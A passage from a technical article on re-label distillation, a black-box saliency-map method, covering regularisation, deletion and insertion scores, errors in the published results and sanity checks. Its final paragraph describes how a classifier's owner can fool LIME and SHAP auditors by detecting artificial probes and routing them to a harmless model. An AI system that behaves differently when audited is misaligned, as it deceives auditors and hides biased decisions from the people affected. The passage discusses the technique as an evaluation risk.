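They derive this zero for any local weighting that treats all directions alike, but the calculation uses the covariances of the unweighted data. A narrow weighting changes these covariances because points very close to the chosen image vary about equally in every direction. Multiplying by the resulting covariance matrix returns nearly the original weights. In the example with A and B, a Gaussian weighting centred on the photograph with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 1 and −0.8. The correction therefore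 needs a neighbourhood wide enough for the brightness to vary visibly in both pixels at once.

PatternLocal needs training images and a coarse description shared by all of them, and a user with query access normally has neither. The probes can replace the training images, but the map then reflects the generator's correlations. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on simulated 64 by 64 images. They defined the correct answer as the pixels of a shape that determined the class, which favours covariances over weights.

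For re-label distillation with pixel inputs, the covariance map is the safer default. No probe changes one pixel alone, so any claim about a single pixel's effect depends almost entirely on the training procedure. The user can display the absolute covariances, because a negative sign only means that darker pixels go with the prediction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* similarly takes absolute values of transformed weights, because arbitrary factors such as the coding of the class labels can affect the signs.

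### Penalties, coarser grids and more probes

A ridge penalty makes the solution unique and reduces noise, but it shrinks some directions far more than others. In a least-squares fit with a penalty of 0.1, an effect keeps 91% of its size along a direction in which the probes have variance 1, but only 9% where the variance is 0.01. The map therefore emphasises whatever the generator varies most. Ridge divides the weight among pixels that vary together exactly as gradient descent starting from zero does.

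A sparse penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, sets most of them to zero. With 700 training probes, it generally keeps at most 700 of the 150,528 weights, which would show up as scattered dots. It does not reveal which of two identical pixels the classifier uses either. In the first shared-credit example, every split of the 2 into non-negative parts has the same penalty, so the choice depends on the software. Haufe and colleagues add that sparse weights may extract a signal present in many channels, so a map with few dots does not show that the classifier relies on a small region.

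Luo and colleagues use a total-variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring weights and so favours flat patches with clear borders. They also study how many queries the estimate needs. Their target is the best linear approximation to the classifier's output under random noise $z$ around the photograph. With $f$ as the output and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the noise, it equals

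$$\gamma = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_0 + z) - f(x_0))\,z\big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the original photograph. Without a penalty, the error scales with $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p$ is the number of pixels and $n$ is the number of queries. One colour channel of a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. With 1,000 queries the square root is about 7, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 5 million queries.

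With the total-variation penalty, Luo and colleagues conclude that about $s\sqrt{p}$ queries are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $s$ is the number of neighbouring pixel pairs with different true weights. A single important square of 50 by 50 pixels has 200 such pairs along its border, and multiplying by $\sqrt{p} = 224$ gives about 45,000 queries per channel. This estimate is optimistic because it omits a factor in their theorem that gets worse as the image grows. It also assumes noise that can vary in every pixel direction. VAE probes do not vary in this way, so the theorem offers no guarantee for re-label distillation.

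Coarser grids help more. Averaging the probes over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels leaves the student with 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 weights, and blocks of 16 by 16 leave it with 588. On the 28 by 28 grid, an important square of about the same size has 24 pairs along its border, and Luo and colleagues' estimate falls to about 670 queries per channel. However, the map loses resolution, so an eye and the cheek around it may share a block. Averaging also hides texture, because shifting stripes by half a stripe can leave a block's average unchanged. Kleinlein and colleagues go further and fit a ridge model to superpixels, irregular regions of similar colour, with one input for each region.

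Luo and colleagues compared maps made with and without a total-variation penalty, using 8 by 8 blocks and 6,000 queries per image. They masked each image in order of importance and measured how much they had to mask before a VGG-19 network changed its prediction. When they masked with black, the figure was 5.6% of the image with the penalty and 6.2% without it. When they shifted the pixel values by 100 instead, it was 17.0% with the penalty and 16.3% without it. The penalty made little difference at this resolution, so most users can start with a coarse grid and an ordinary ridge penalty.

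Halving the random error takes four times as many queries. If the decoder is close to linear, the first 501 images already cover all 500 latent directions, so further probes only measure the same directions more precisely. Separating the fish from the rim requires a generator that can move them independently, or blocks large enough to contain both.

### When the classifier is not locally linear

A linear student assumes that each pixel's effect is the same throughout the neighbourhood and that the effects add up. Redundant evidence violates the second assumption. Suppose a bowl holds two goldfish, and either one is enough for the prediction. If each fish is missing from half the probes, independently of the other, the best linear fit gives each fish a weight of 0.5. But both fish are present in the photograph, so removing only one doesn't change the prediction.

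A different failure occurs when opposite changes have the same effect. For example, the classifier may become less confident whether the fish moves left or right. The score then has no overall trend, so the linear weight for the movement is zero even though the classifier is very sensitive to it. This could be common for photographs that the classifier recognises with high confidence, because almost any change makes them less typical. The kept probes would then be surrounded by the shifted probes, and no flat boundary could separate the two groups.

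The width of the neighbourhood can change the sign of a weight. Suppose the score is $z - z^3$, where $z$ is the signed distance from the photograph along some direction. If $z$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best linear fit has slope $1 - 3\sigma^2$. This slope is close to 1 when $\sigma$ is very small, 0.25 at $\sigma = 0.5$, and −2 at $\sigma = 1$. Luo and colleagues note that a very wide neighbourhood may no longer be useful for interpreting the model at the photograph, while a very narrow one makes the estimate noisy if the classifier's output varies sharply.

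Two comparisons can reveal these failures without further queries. The user can first predict the targets using only each probe's latent distance from the photograph. If distance predicts them better than the linear student does, the kept probes probably form a central cluster. The user can also make separate maps from the nearer and farther halves of the probes. If these maps differ more than maps from two random halves do, the classifier's response changes with distance, and a single map of the whole neighbourhood averages over that change.

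## What the published tests measured and found

Hua and colleagues evaluated their maps with two scores, deletion and insertion. For each score, they changed the photograph pixel by pixel, in the map's order of importance, and tracked the probability of the predicted class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced these scores alongside its own method for making saliency maps.

### How the scores work

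To compute the deletion score, the evaluator first records the probability of the predicted class on the original photograph. The evaluator then sets pixels to zero in order of ranked importance, starting with the most important, and queries the classifier after each step until every pixel is zero. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A lower score is better because it means the probability fell early.

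Suppose the classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.88 for the photograph, then 0.20, 0.05, 0.01 and 0 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.175. If a poorer map gives 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0 after the four removals, the area is 0.41.

The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the photograph. The evaluator puts the original pixels back, most important first, and again measures the area under the curve. Here a high score is good, because it means a few pixels were enough to restore the prediction.

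Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant in the deletion test because blurring a small region barely affects a good classifier, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. They used a blurred background in the insertion test because it avoids most of the hard edges that a constant background creates around restored patches. Those edges can add false evidence. For example, the classifier may classify an oval patch as a balloon.

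### The 2021 results

Hua and colleagues report their method's average scores on ImageNet's validation photographs for ResNet50 and VGG16, alongside those of LIME, described earlier, and four other methods. The sliding-window method covers one square of the photograph at a time and records how far the class probability drops. Grad-CAM combines a network's internal activations, using gradients to weight them. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gives the masked photograph. FGVis, from *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019), uses gradients to search for the fewest pixels whose removal destroys the prediction.

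| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| FGVis | 0.0644 | 0.0636 | – | – |
| Re-label distillation | 0.0627 | 0.0513 | 0.7190 | 0.7981 |

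Re-label distillation has the best score in three of the four columns, and RISE beats it on insertion for ResNet50. Hua and colleagues also include Excitation backprop, Extremal perturbations and Score-CAM in their comparison, but they show only example maps for these methods and no scores.

If the probability started at 0.9 and fell in a straight line to zero as pixels were deleted, a deletion score of 0.0627 would mean that it reached zero after 13.9% of the pixels had gone. FGVis's score would correspond to 14.3% and RISE's to 23.9%. The advantage over RISE is therefore substantial, but the advantage over FGVis on ResNet50 is only 0.0017, or less than half a percent of the image. On VGG16, the advantage over FGVis is 0.0123, or about 2.7% of the image by the same calculation.

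Re-label distillation achieved this with fairly few queries, using 1,000 probes per photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per photograph for RISE on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, and 1,000 samples for LIME.

### Errors in the paper and borrowed numbers

The table above corrects a mistake in Hua and colleagues' table, which swapped the deletion scores for Grad-CAM and the sliding window. Petsiuk and colleagues' original table and Wagner and colleagues' copy of it both have the scores the other way round. The swap doesn't affect the ranking of re-label distillation, but it makes Grad-CAM look like the worst method on deletion when the sliding window was the worst.

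Hua and colleagues write that their method falls slightly short of RISE on insertion for VGG16, but in their table it is ahead by 0.1318 on VGG16 and behind by 0.0077 on ResNet50. They probably named the wrong network.

A more serious problem is that Hua and colleagues did not run the competing methods themselves. They write that they took the baseline results from the RISE paper, but FGVis came out a year after RISE, so its scores must have another source. They match the scores Wagner and colleagues published. The comparison is fair only if all three groups used the same network weights, the same constant for deleted pixels and the same blur. Petsiuk and colleagues downloaded their ImageNet networks from PyTorch's public collection. Hua and colleagues do not say where they got theirs, or which constant and blur they used.

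These choices can greatly change the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) reran several methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, using versions of the networks from a different software library and starting insertion from a black image instead of a blurred one.

| Method and network | Deletion, 2018 | Deletion, 2022 | Insertion, 2018 | Insertion, 2022 |
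|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, ResNet50 | 0.108 | 0.114 | 0.727 | 0.554 |
| RISE, VGG16 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.666 | 0.485 |
| LIME, ResNet50 | 0.122 | 0.186 | 0.694 | 0.472 |
| LIME, VGG16 | 0.101 | 0.258 | 0.617 | 0.273 |

RISE's insertion score on VGG16 fell by 0.18 between the two studies, more than the 0.13 by which re-label distillation beat it. RISE's deletion scores hardly changed, but LIME's deletion score on VGG16 more than doubled. Different LIME settings or network weights may have caused that increase. The black starting image cannot explain it, because the deletion test doesn't use one.

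The deletion results in the 2021 table are more convincing than the insertion results, at least against RISE, because a change of 0.006 to 0.008 in RISE's deletion score would not close the gap of about 0.045. However, a change of that size is much larger than the 0.0017 gap between re-label distillation and FGVis.

Hua and colleagues call their results "significantly better" but report no significance test. When Novello and colleagues tested these two networks on 1,000 photographs, the error margins on the deletion scores were at least 0.003. Averaging over all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would shrink such a margin about sevenfold, to roughly 0.0005, so the gap of 0.0017 could then be a real difference between the two sets of numbers. But Hua and colleagues don't state how many of these photographs they used, and a larger sample would not remove differences in the constant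 or the network weights.

### The odd result on VGG16

Every baseline with an insertion score does 0.06 to 0.08 worse on VGG16 than on ResNet50, whereas re-label distillation does 0.08 better.

The baselines' pattern arises because VGG16 is generally less certain of its predictions than ResNet50, and a less certain network produces lower curves in both tests. Wagner and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one class and 6.91 when it spreads it evenly over 1,000. On 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, the average was 1.06 for VGG16 and 0.67 for ResNet50. Lower curves reduce both scores, which looks like an improvement in deletion and a deterioration in insertion. All four baselines with both scores show both drops, whereas re-label distillation shows only the drop in deletion.

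Hua and colleagues do not comment on the reversal. It could be a misprint, but swapping their two insertion scores does not make the paper consistent, because the method would then beat RISE on both networks and the paper's remark about a shortfall would make no sense.

The VGG16 insertion score of 0.80 is possible in principle. An insertion curve ends at the classifier's probability for the complete photograph, but it can rise higher on the way, for instance when the fish has been restored and a distracting background has not. For the whole curve to average 0.80, including the blurred start, the probability has to be very high almost throughout. Hua and colleagues do not report the average probability for the unaltered photographs, which would help readers judge how plausible the score is. The score is weak evidence for the method until someone reproduces it.

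### Missing measurements

Each run of re-label distillation draws new noise and therefore new probes, so two runs will produce different maps of the same photograph. Hua and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the spread of the method's average scores is unknown. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times and found that its average scores had standard deviations of 0.0005 for deletion and 0.0006 for insertion on ResNet50, and 0.0025 and 0.0014 on VGG16. RISE's insertion lead of 0.0077 on ResNet50 is about 13 times its run-to-run standard deviation. Even if the average scores for re-label distillation varied little, individual maps could still be unstable, because differences between maps can cancel out over thousands of photographs.

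The published tests also don't report the student's fidelity, meaning how well it imitates the classifier. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) lists fidelity among the most widely used measures for surrogates. It would have to be measured on new probes, because the student can fit its training probes without learning anything general. Without that measurement, nobody can tell whether a high-scoring map came from a student that imitated the classifier well.

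It is also unclear which part of the method produces the good scores. LIME also fits a linear model to about 1,000 altered copies of a photograph, yet its deletion score is nearly twice as high. The difference might come from the VAE, the relabelling, the probabilities in the loss or just the resolution of the map. LIME gives one score to a whole region, so the deletion test has to remove the region's unimportant pixels along with the important ones. If each pixel has its own score, the test can remove the important ones first. Wagner and colleagues attribute FGVis's low deletion scores to this ability to show fine detail. Testing a version of re-label distillation with one weight per region on the same photographs as LIME would separate the effect of resolution from the others.

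Hua and colleagues claim that their maps mark the target area more accurately than those of other methods, but they support this only with example pictures. The pointing game, a standard test of such claims, counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel on the map lies inside a box that people have drawn around the object. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with annotated objects, RISE scored 87.3% for VGG16, while the best method with access to the network's internals scored 80.0%. For ResNet50, RISE scored 88.9%, slightly below the 90.6% of CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM. On MSCOCO, another annotated collection, RISE scored only 50.7% for VGG16 and 55.6% for ResNet50.

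The pointing game can count a correct map as a miss, for example when a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them and the map highlights that road. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion and insertion metrics for this reason.

### The case for deletion and insertion

The strongest argument for these scores is that they test a map against the classifier rather than people's expectations. If a network identifies cows by the grass, deleting the grass should lower the probability of "cow", and a map that ranks the grass first will score better. The scores also need no human annotation or access to the classifier's internals, only extra queries. Wagner and colleagues' deletion test used 175 steps per photograph, with smaller steps at the start, where the class probability usually falls fastest.

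Re-label distillation trains its student on smooth, VAE-generated variants, never on photographs with grey holes. If its ranking still predicts which pixels the classifier needs when they turn grey, the map has passed a test that differs from its training. Some competing methods are less independent of the test. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, observe that if a map's goals are low deletion and high insertion, it is natural to optimise them directly, and that an earlier mask-based method already did so for deletion. FGVis is similar, since it stops its search once the class probability falls below 2% of its original value. It is impressive, and a little surprising, that re-label distillation, with only query access to the classifier, scores better on deletion than a gradient-based search for the most damaging pixels to remove.

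### The objections

Photographs with deleted pixels raise the same problem as unrealistic probes. When the probability drops, the cause may be the missing fish or the strange grey patch. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) make this point about explanation methods that cover parts of the image in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*. It applies equally to tests that cover parts of the image.

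An experiment by Wagner and colleagues shows how misleading such images can be. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked the class that the network rated least likely and searched for a mask that would produce it. The mask could only dim the photograph's own pixels, separately in each colour channel. Without safeguards, the search succeeded for every photograph on all four networks. VGG16, for example, labelled a masked photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as a limousine with a probability of 1. When they blocked changes that would activate a neuron more strongly than the original photograph did, the success rate fell to 0.2% on VGG16 and to zero on the other three networks.

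An ordinary deletion test does not search for such masks, so the danger is smaller, but deleting scattered pixels can still distort the score. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently in RISE because such small changes can make the classifier's output vary a lot. If a map had one noisy weight per pixel, the test would delete pixels in a speckled pattern, which might lower the probability quickly even if the map had not located the fish. Speckle might also raise the insertion score, because scattered sharp pixels restore some detail across the whole blurred photograph. Hua and colleagues give no score for pixels removed in random order, so readers cannot rule out that speckle contributed to the results.

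The constant is not neutral either. Because the average colour is usually subtracted from images, a pixel value of zero is mid-grey. For an entirely grey image, Wagner and colleagues measured an entropy of 6.31 for VGG16 but only 5.09 for ResNet50. The ResNet50 figure is equivalent to a choice among about 160 equally likely classes. A blurred photograph gives the classifier more evidence. With their stronger blur, ResNet50's average entropy was 3.22, equivalent to about 25 classes. An insertion test that starts from a light blur may therefore begin with much of the evidence already present.

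Sharp maps score better on deletion because the most decisive pixels are removed first, while more diffuse maps score better on insertion because restoring some of the surroundings helps the classifier recognise the object. Novello and colleagues showed this with their own method by changing only the size of the grid on which it computes importance. They averaged the results over 27 runs on 1,000 photographs with MobileNetV2, a small network. When they refined the grid from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. A researcher could therefore improve either score by changing the grid size, without learning anything new about the classifier.

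Novello and colleagues trust deletion more than insertion. Deletion starts from the photograph, and most of the drop in the classifier's output happens within the first few steps, while the image still resembles the original. Insertion starts from an artificial image, so its score depends more on which starting image is chosen. This is another reason to rely more on the deletion columns in the 2021 results.

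They also used a third measure, μFidelity. It sets random groups of pixels, 20% of the image at a time, to the constant and calculates

$$\mu\text{Fidelity} = \mathrm{Corr}\left(\sum_{i \in u} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_u)\right)$$

where $u$ is the group, $g_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ on the map, $f(x)$ is the class probability for the photograph and $f(x_u)$ is the probability after the change. If the map is right about how much each pixel matters, groups with a high total importance should cause large drops. For ResNet50, no method they tested averaged a correlation above 0.23. RISE, which had the best insertion score, reached only 0.18, while the black-box method with the worst insertion score reached 0.23. With error margins of about 0.03, this difference is not conclusive. But correlations this low suggest that a map can rank the most important pixels fairly well and still be a poor guide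 to how much an arbitrary part of the image matters.

### Alternatives to simple removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images. The evaluator replaces the pixels that the maps rank highest with grey in all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on images with grey patches, a fall in accuracy should reflect the lost information and not the unfamiliarity of the patches.

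ROAR is hardly practical for re-label distillation. It needs a map for every training image, and at 1,000 queries per map, ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs would take about 1.3 billion queries before any retraining. A user who can only query the classifier cannot retrain it. ROAR also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which is slightly different from what the original classifier relied on. If the bowl alone is enough to identify a goldfish, the new network may learn to use it, and accuracy will stay high even if the original classifier used only the fish.

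ROAD, "remove and debias", needs no retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the gap less conspicuous and hides its outline, since a fish-shaped grey hole still contains a good deal of information about what was removed. ROAD only needs to query the classifier, so a user could apply it to re-label distillation with almost as little computation as the ordinary deletion test. The diffusion-based test of 2025, which repaints regions to resemble the classifier's second choice, produces more realistic images but requires more computation.

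Valois and colleagues also object to deletion and insertion because the scores are hard to relate to anything visible on the map. They instead propose "minimal size", the smallest share of pixels, taken in the map's order of importance, that approximately reproduces the network's original output. A result of 12% is easy to understand, but the network still has to process an image with the other 88% masked out, so the measure does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Valois and colleagues compare the network's internal features, but a user with only query access could compare the class probabilities.

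None of these measures shows whether a map helps anyone. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Novello's co-authors, reports tests of saliency methods with users in realistic tasks. The maps revealed a classifier's biases in simple settings, but did little to help people understand the model in complex ones. Hua and colleagues describe their maps as more intuitive than others but did not test them with users.

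## Checking a map before relying on it

Deletion and insertion scores are averages over thousands of photographs, but a user has to decide whether to trust one map. Five checks can help, though Hua and colleagues report none of them. Two reuse the existing probes, one needs another 1,000 queries, and two need a network that the user can train or reset. All five require that the photograph has passed the reconstruction check.

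### Fidelity on held-out probes

The user runs the student on the 150 probes set aside before training and counts how often it predicts the right label. Its accuracy should exceed the majority-label rate, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. If 62% of the held-out probes are labelled "kept", that rate is 0.62.

Accuracy on the training probes proves very little, because the student has enough weights to fit any labels on 1,000 linearly independent probes, even random ones. An exactly linear decoder would barely help, although it limits the probes to 500 dimensions. If each label were decided by a coin toss, a standard counting result shows that a linear boundary could still separate 1,000 such probes slightly more than half the time, and 700 almost always. Bodria and colleagues define a surrogate's fidelity as its agreement with the black box on the instances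 used to train it, but that measure is useless here because the student has 150 times as many weights as training examples.

With 150 held-out probes, the standard error of the accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so a lead of 2 points over the majority rate means nothing. Rotating the held-out set through all 1,000 probes (cross-validation) reduces the error to about 1.5 points without new queries. The user can also measure the fit to the combined targets $t_i$:

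$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - t_i)^2}{\sum_i (\bar{t} - t_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the student's output for held-out probe $i$ and $\bar{t}$ is the average training target. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and a value of 0 or less means the student predicts no better than a constant.

There is no agreed accuracy threshold. If always guessing the majority class is right 62% of the time, a linear model with 85% accuracy makes about 60% fewer errors, which is a reasonable basis for looking at the map. If accuracy is much lower, the user can retrain on 350 of the 700 training probes. If accuracy then clearly drops, adding probes to the original 700 should help. If it stays about the same, the user can try a more flexible model, such as a random forest on the latent vectors. If that model predicts well, the boundary is probably curved and a linear map will describe it badly.

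High fidelity is necessary but doesn't settle which pixels matter, because many different sets of weights give the same predictions on these probes.

### Repetition with new seeds

To check a map, the user draws new noise, labels 1,000 new probes, trains a second student on them and correlates the two maps pixel by pixel. Retraining on the old probes is not enough, because the loss with a ridge penalty has a single minimum, so the software returns the same map even if that map is wrong.

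If each map consists of a common pattern plus independent noise, the correlation $r$ estimates the pattern's share of the variance. At $r = 0.8$, a fifth of the variance is noise, and at $r = 0.2$, four fifths. Averaging $k$ maps raises the expected correlation between two such averages to

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Averaging ten maps with $r = 0.2$ would bring the correlation between averages to 0.71, but each average would take 10,000 queries. The user can also estimate the correlation between full-size runs without new queries, by training one student on each half of the existing probes and applying the formula with $k = 2$. If the two students' maps correlate at 0.5, the formula suggests a correlation of about 0.67 between full-size runs.

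The correlation should use the signed maps, because taking absolute values or multiplying by each pixel's standard deviation adds a pattern that both maps share whatever the classifier does. Smooth maps can also correlate by chance. If ten latent directions account for most of the variation, two unrelated maps will typically correlate at around 0.3 or −0.3. Shuffling the labels, as described below, gives the actual chance level.

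A map can be stable across runs and still be wrong. An uncentred student's map contains a copy of the photograph that is almost identical in every run, so comparing runs doesn't expose it.

Researchers also use "stability" to mean that similar images should get similar explanations. Bodria and colleagues measure it as the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input. Kiourti and colleagues object that a classifier can respond quite differently to two images that look alike to a person, and that the explanation should then change too. They count images as similar only if the logit for the predicted class is also nearly the same, and then average the distance between the explanations. A user of re-label distillation can approximate this by picking a few probes with almost the same goldfish probability as the photograph and making a map for each. Each map takes 1,000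 queries.

Instability may come from the classifier. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, kept the explanation method fixed and changed how they trained the network. On CIFAR-10, training against adversarial perturbations raised the sparsity of gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, where higher means more concentrated. But the maps also became less stable, with a measure of how much they change relative to the network's output rising from 2.33 to 2.55. Smoothing the network's internal features recovered much of the lost stability on small images of clothing, but very little on CIFAR-10. The 65 participants in a user study found the smoothed maps more trustworthy, which doesn't show that the maps were more accurate. A user therefore has to repeat the seed check for each classifier.

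### Shuffled labels

Next the user shuffles the targets among the training probes, moving each soft target and its label as a pair, and retrains the student with the same settings. Because the probes no longer match their targets, the student's held-out accuracy should fall to the majority rate or below, and its signed map should have no consistent relation to the map from the unshuffled targets.

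Doing this 99 times takes some computing but no queries. If the real student's held-out $R^2$ is higher than all 99 shuffled ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 100. The user can make the same comparison for each block of a coarse map and hide blocks whose real weight is no larger than the shuffled weights. On a 28 by 28 grid, about 8 of the 784 blocks would still pass a 1% threshold by chance.

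If the map still shows the photograph after the labels are shuffled, the student was probably trained on uncentred pixels or without a proper intercept. Maps of absolute weights can also keep some structure because a strongly penalised student's weights are roughly a random mixture of probes after shuffling, so they are largest where the probes vary most. If the VAE mostly varies the fish, the map will still show a fish-shaped patch. Shuffling therefore shouldn't be expected to produce even noise, but it should eliminate the fidelity and the agreement between signed maps.

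### A classifier with random weights

Shuffling tests the student, but the user can test the whole procedure by replacing the target classifier with a randomly weighted network of the same design and explaining that network's output on the same probes. A user with only query access can't reset the target's weights, but can run this check on a public network such as ResNet50.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

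"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that multiply a gradient by the pixel values. The outline of a bird stayed visible in the maps after the weights in many layers had been replaced with random ones. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when absolute values were compared, but dropped to about zero almost immediately when signs were kept. In a linear model, random weights look like white noise, but multiplying them by a photograph produces what looks like a noisy photograph. A user of re-label distillation who displays weight times pixel value for a photograph of a goldfish can therefore expect to see a goldfish, whatever the student has learned.

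In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the classifier's own training labels and trained it until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The image's structure again remained visible in the maps that had been multiplied by the input.

In re-label distillation, a random network may give every probe the same class, which leaves the student with only one label. The user can instead take the log-odds of the network's top two classes for the photograph and rescale them to the mean and spread of the original log-odds. The resulting map should correlate with the real one no more strongly than the shuffled maps do.

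The significance of passing a sanity check depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data distribution. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on scenes with several objects, only one of which determined the label. If a photograph contains only a fish, good and bad maps may both highlight it. A photograph with a fish and a teapot is much more informative when maps are made for two classifiers, one trained to recognise fish and the other teapots.

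The result also depends on how similarity between maps is measured. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the layer-by-layer test to its own network and found the maps more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The test can also be very easy to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed when the researchers completely randomised a simple network. Passing therefore rules out only gross insensitivity to the network, though failing is still a good reason to reject a method.

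### A planted cue

None of these checks can confirm that a map is correct, because the correct map for the goldfish is unknown. Training a classifier to depend on a known cue solves this problem, at least for that classifier.

If dogs always appear on one background and birds on another, a network could use either the animal or the background to classify the images, so we can't tell which one a map should highlight. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, showed that a network trained on one such data set could succeed using either. They instead reassigned the labels at random and then added a cue, such as a watermark, only to images with the new positive label. Nothing else in the image predicts the new label, so a network with near-perfect accuracy must be using the cue.

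They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with five kinds of cue, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these they computed the share of the map that fell on the region the cue could alter:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$ and $F$ is the region. The share should be close to 100%, and no method reached that consistently. The best was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. It averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a map of uniform scores would get 40%.

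For re-label distillation, the user can plant a bright 32 by 32 patch in one corner, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. It is worth confirming that the classifier depends on this patch. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) add a spurious cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and count how many switch to the cue's class. They treat a network as dependent if the share that switches is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. The user then runs the whole procedure with two generators.

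This test trains the VAE on images in which the patch appears at random, regardless of content, so that the generator can vary the patch. Some probes should then lose the patch while the rest of the scene stays much the same, and the classifier's predictions for them should change. The procedure passes if most of the map's score falls in the corner where the patch appears. Failing this test is serious because the probes contained the evidence and the procedure missed it.

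If the generator puts the same patch in the corner of every probe, the pixels there never vary, so the map leaves the corner blank. If the patch alone decides the class, every label will be 1, and the user will notice that something is wrong. A classifier that uses both the patch and the fish is more dangerous, because its labels vary and the student can have good fidelity, yet the map shows the fish and not the patch. Users should see this happen once before drawing conclusions from a blank region in a real map.

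The test also needs a control classifier trained on images where the patch appears but does not help predict the class. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this need in *Feature salience*, where they trained networks on 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in one version of the dataset, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. They repeated the experiment with five data splits and five sets of starting weights. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

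| Watermark in training | Tested with the uneven watermark | Tested with the even watermark | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained with the uneven watermark clearly used it, since their performance collapsed when it stopped being informative. Yet the saliency maps highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variance in the watermark area's relative importance, while whether the network had learned to use it explained at most 3%. The watermark also lost importance when Clark and colleagues encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones, although this didn't change the information in the image.

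I would not transfer these percentages to re-label distillation, because all five methods in the study use the network's internals.

A highlighted patch is weak evidence until the user compares it with the map for a control classifier. The user should also compare both maps with an edge-detected copy of the photograph, because the maps in the study often looked much like one.

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found the same kind of false alarm with hospital X-rays and dog photographs, where gradient-based maps tended to point to cues that the network did not use. The maps could reveal a visible cue, such as a hospital tag, if the person already suspected it, but did worse with a blurred background. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. No type of explanation helped them find the defect without a hint about the cue, and saliency maps did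 not help even with a hint. Adebayo (2020) had already reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* that people relied mostly on the classifier's predictions and not on the maps.

### Classifiers built to mislead

The owner of a classifier may want its explanations to look harmless. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner can achieve this when an explainer uses artificial inputs. The owner uses a detector to send real inputs to a biased model and artificial ones to a harmless model. Customers then get biased decisions, while an auditor who sends perturbed inputs gets an explanation of the harmless model.

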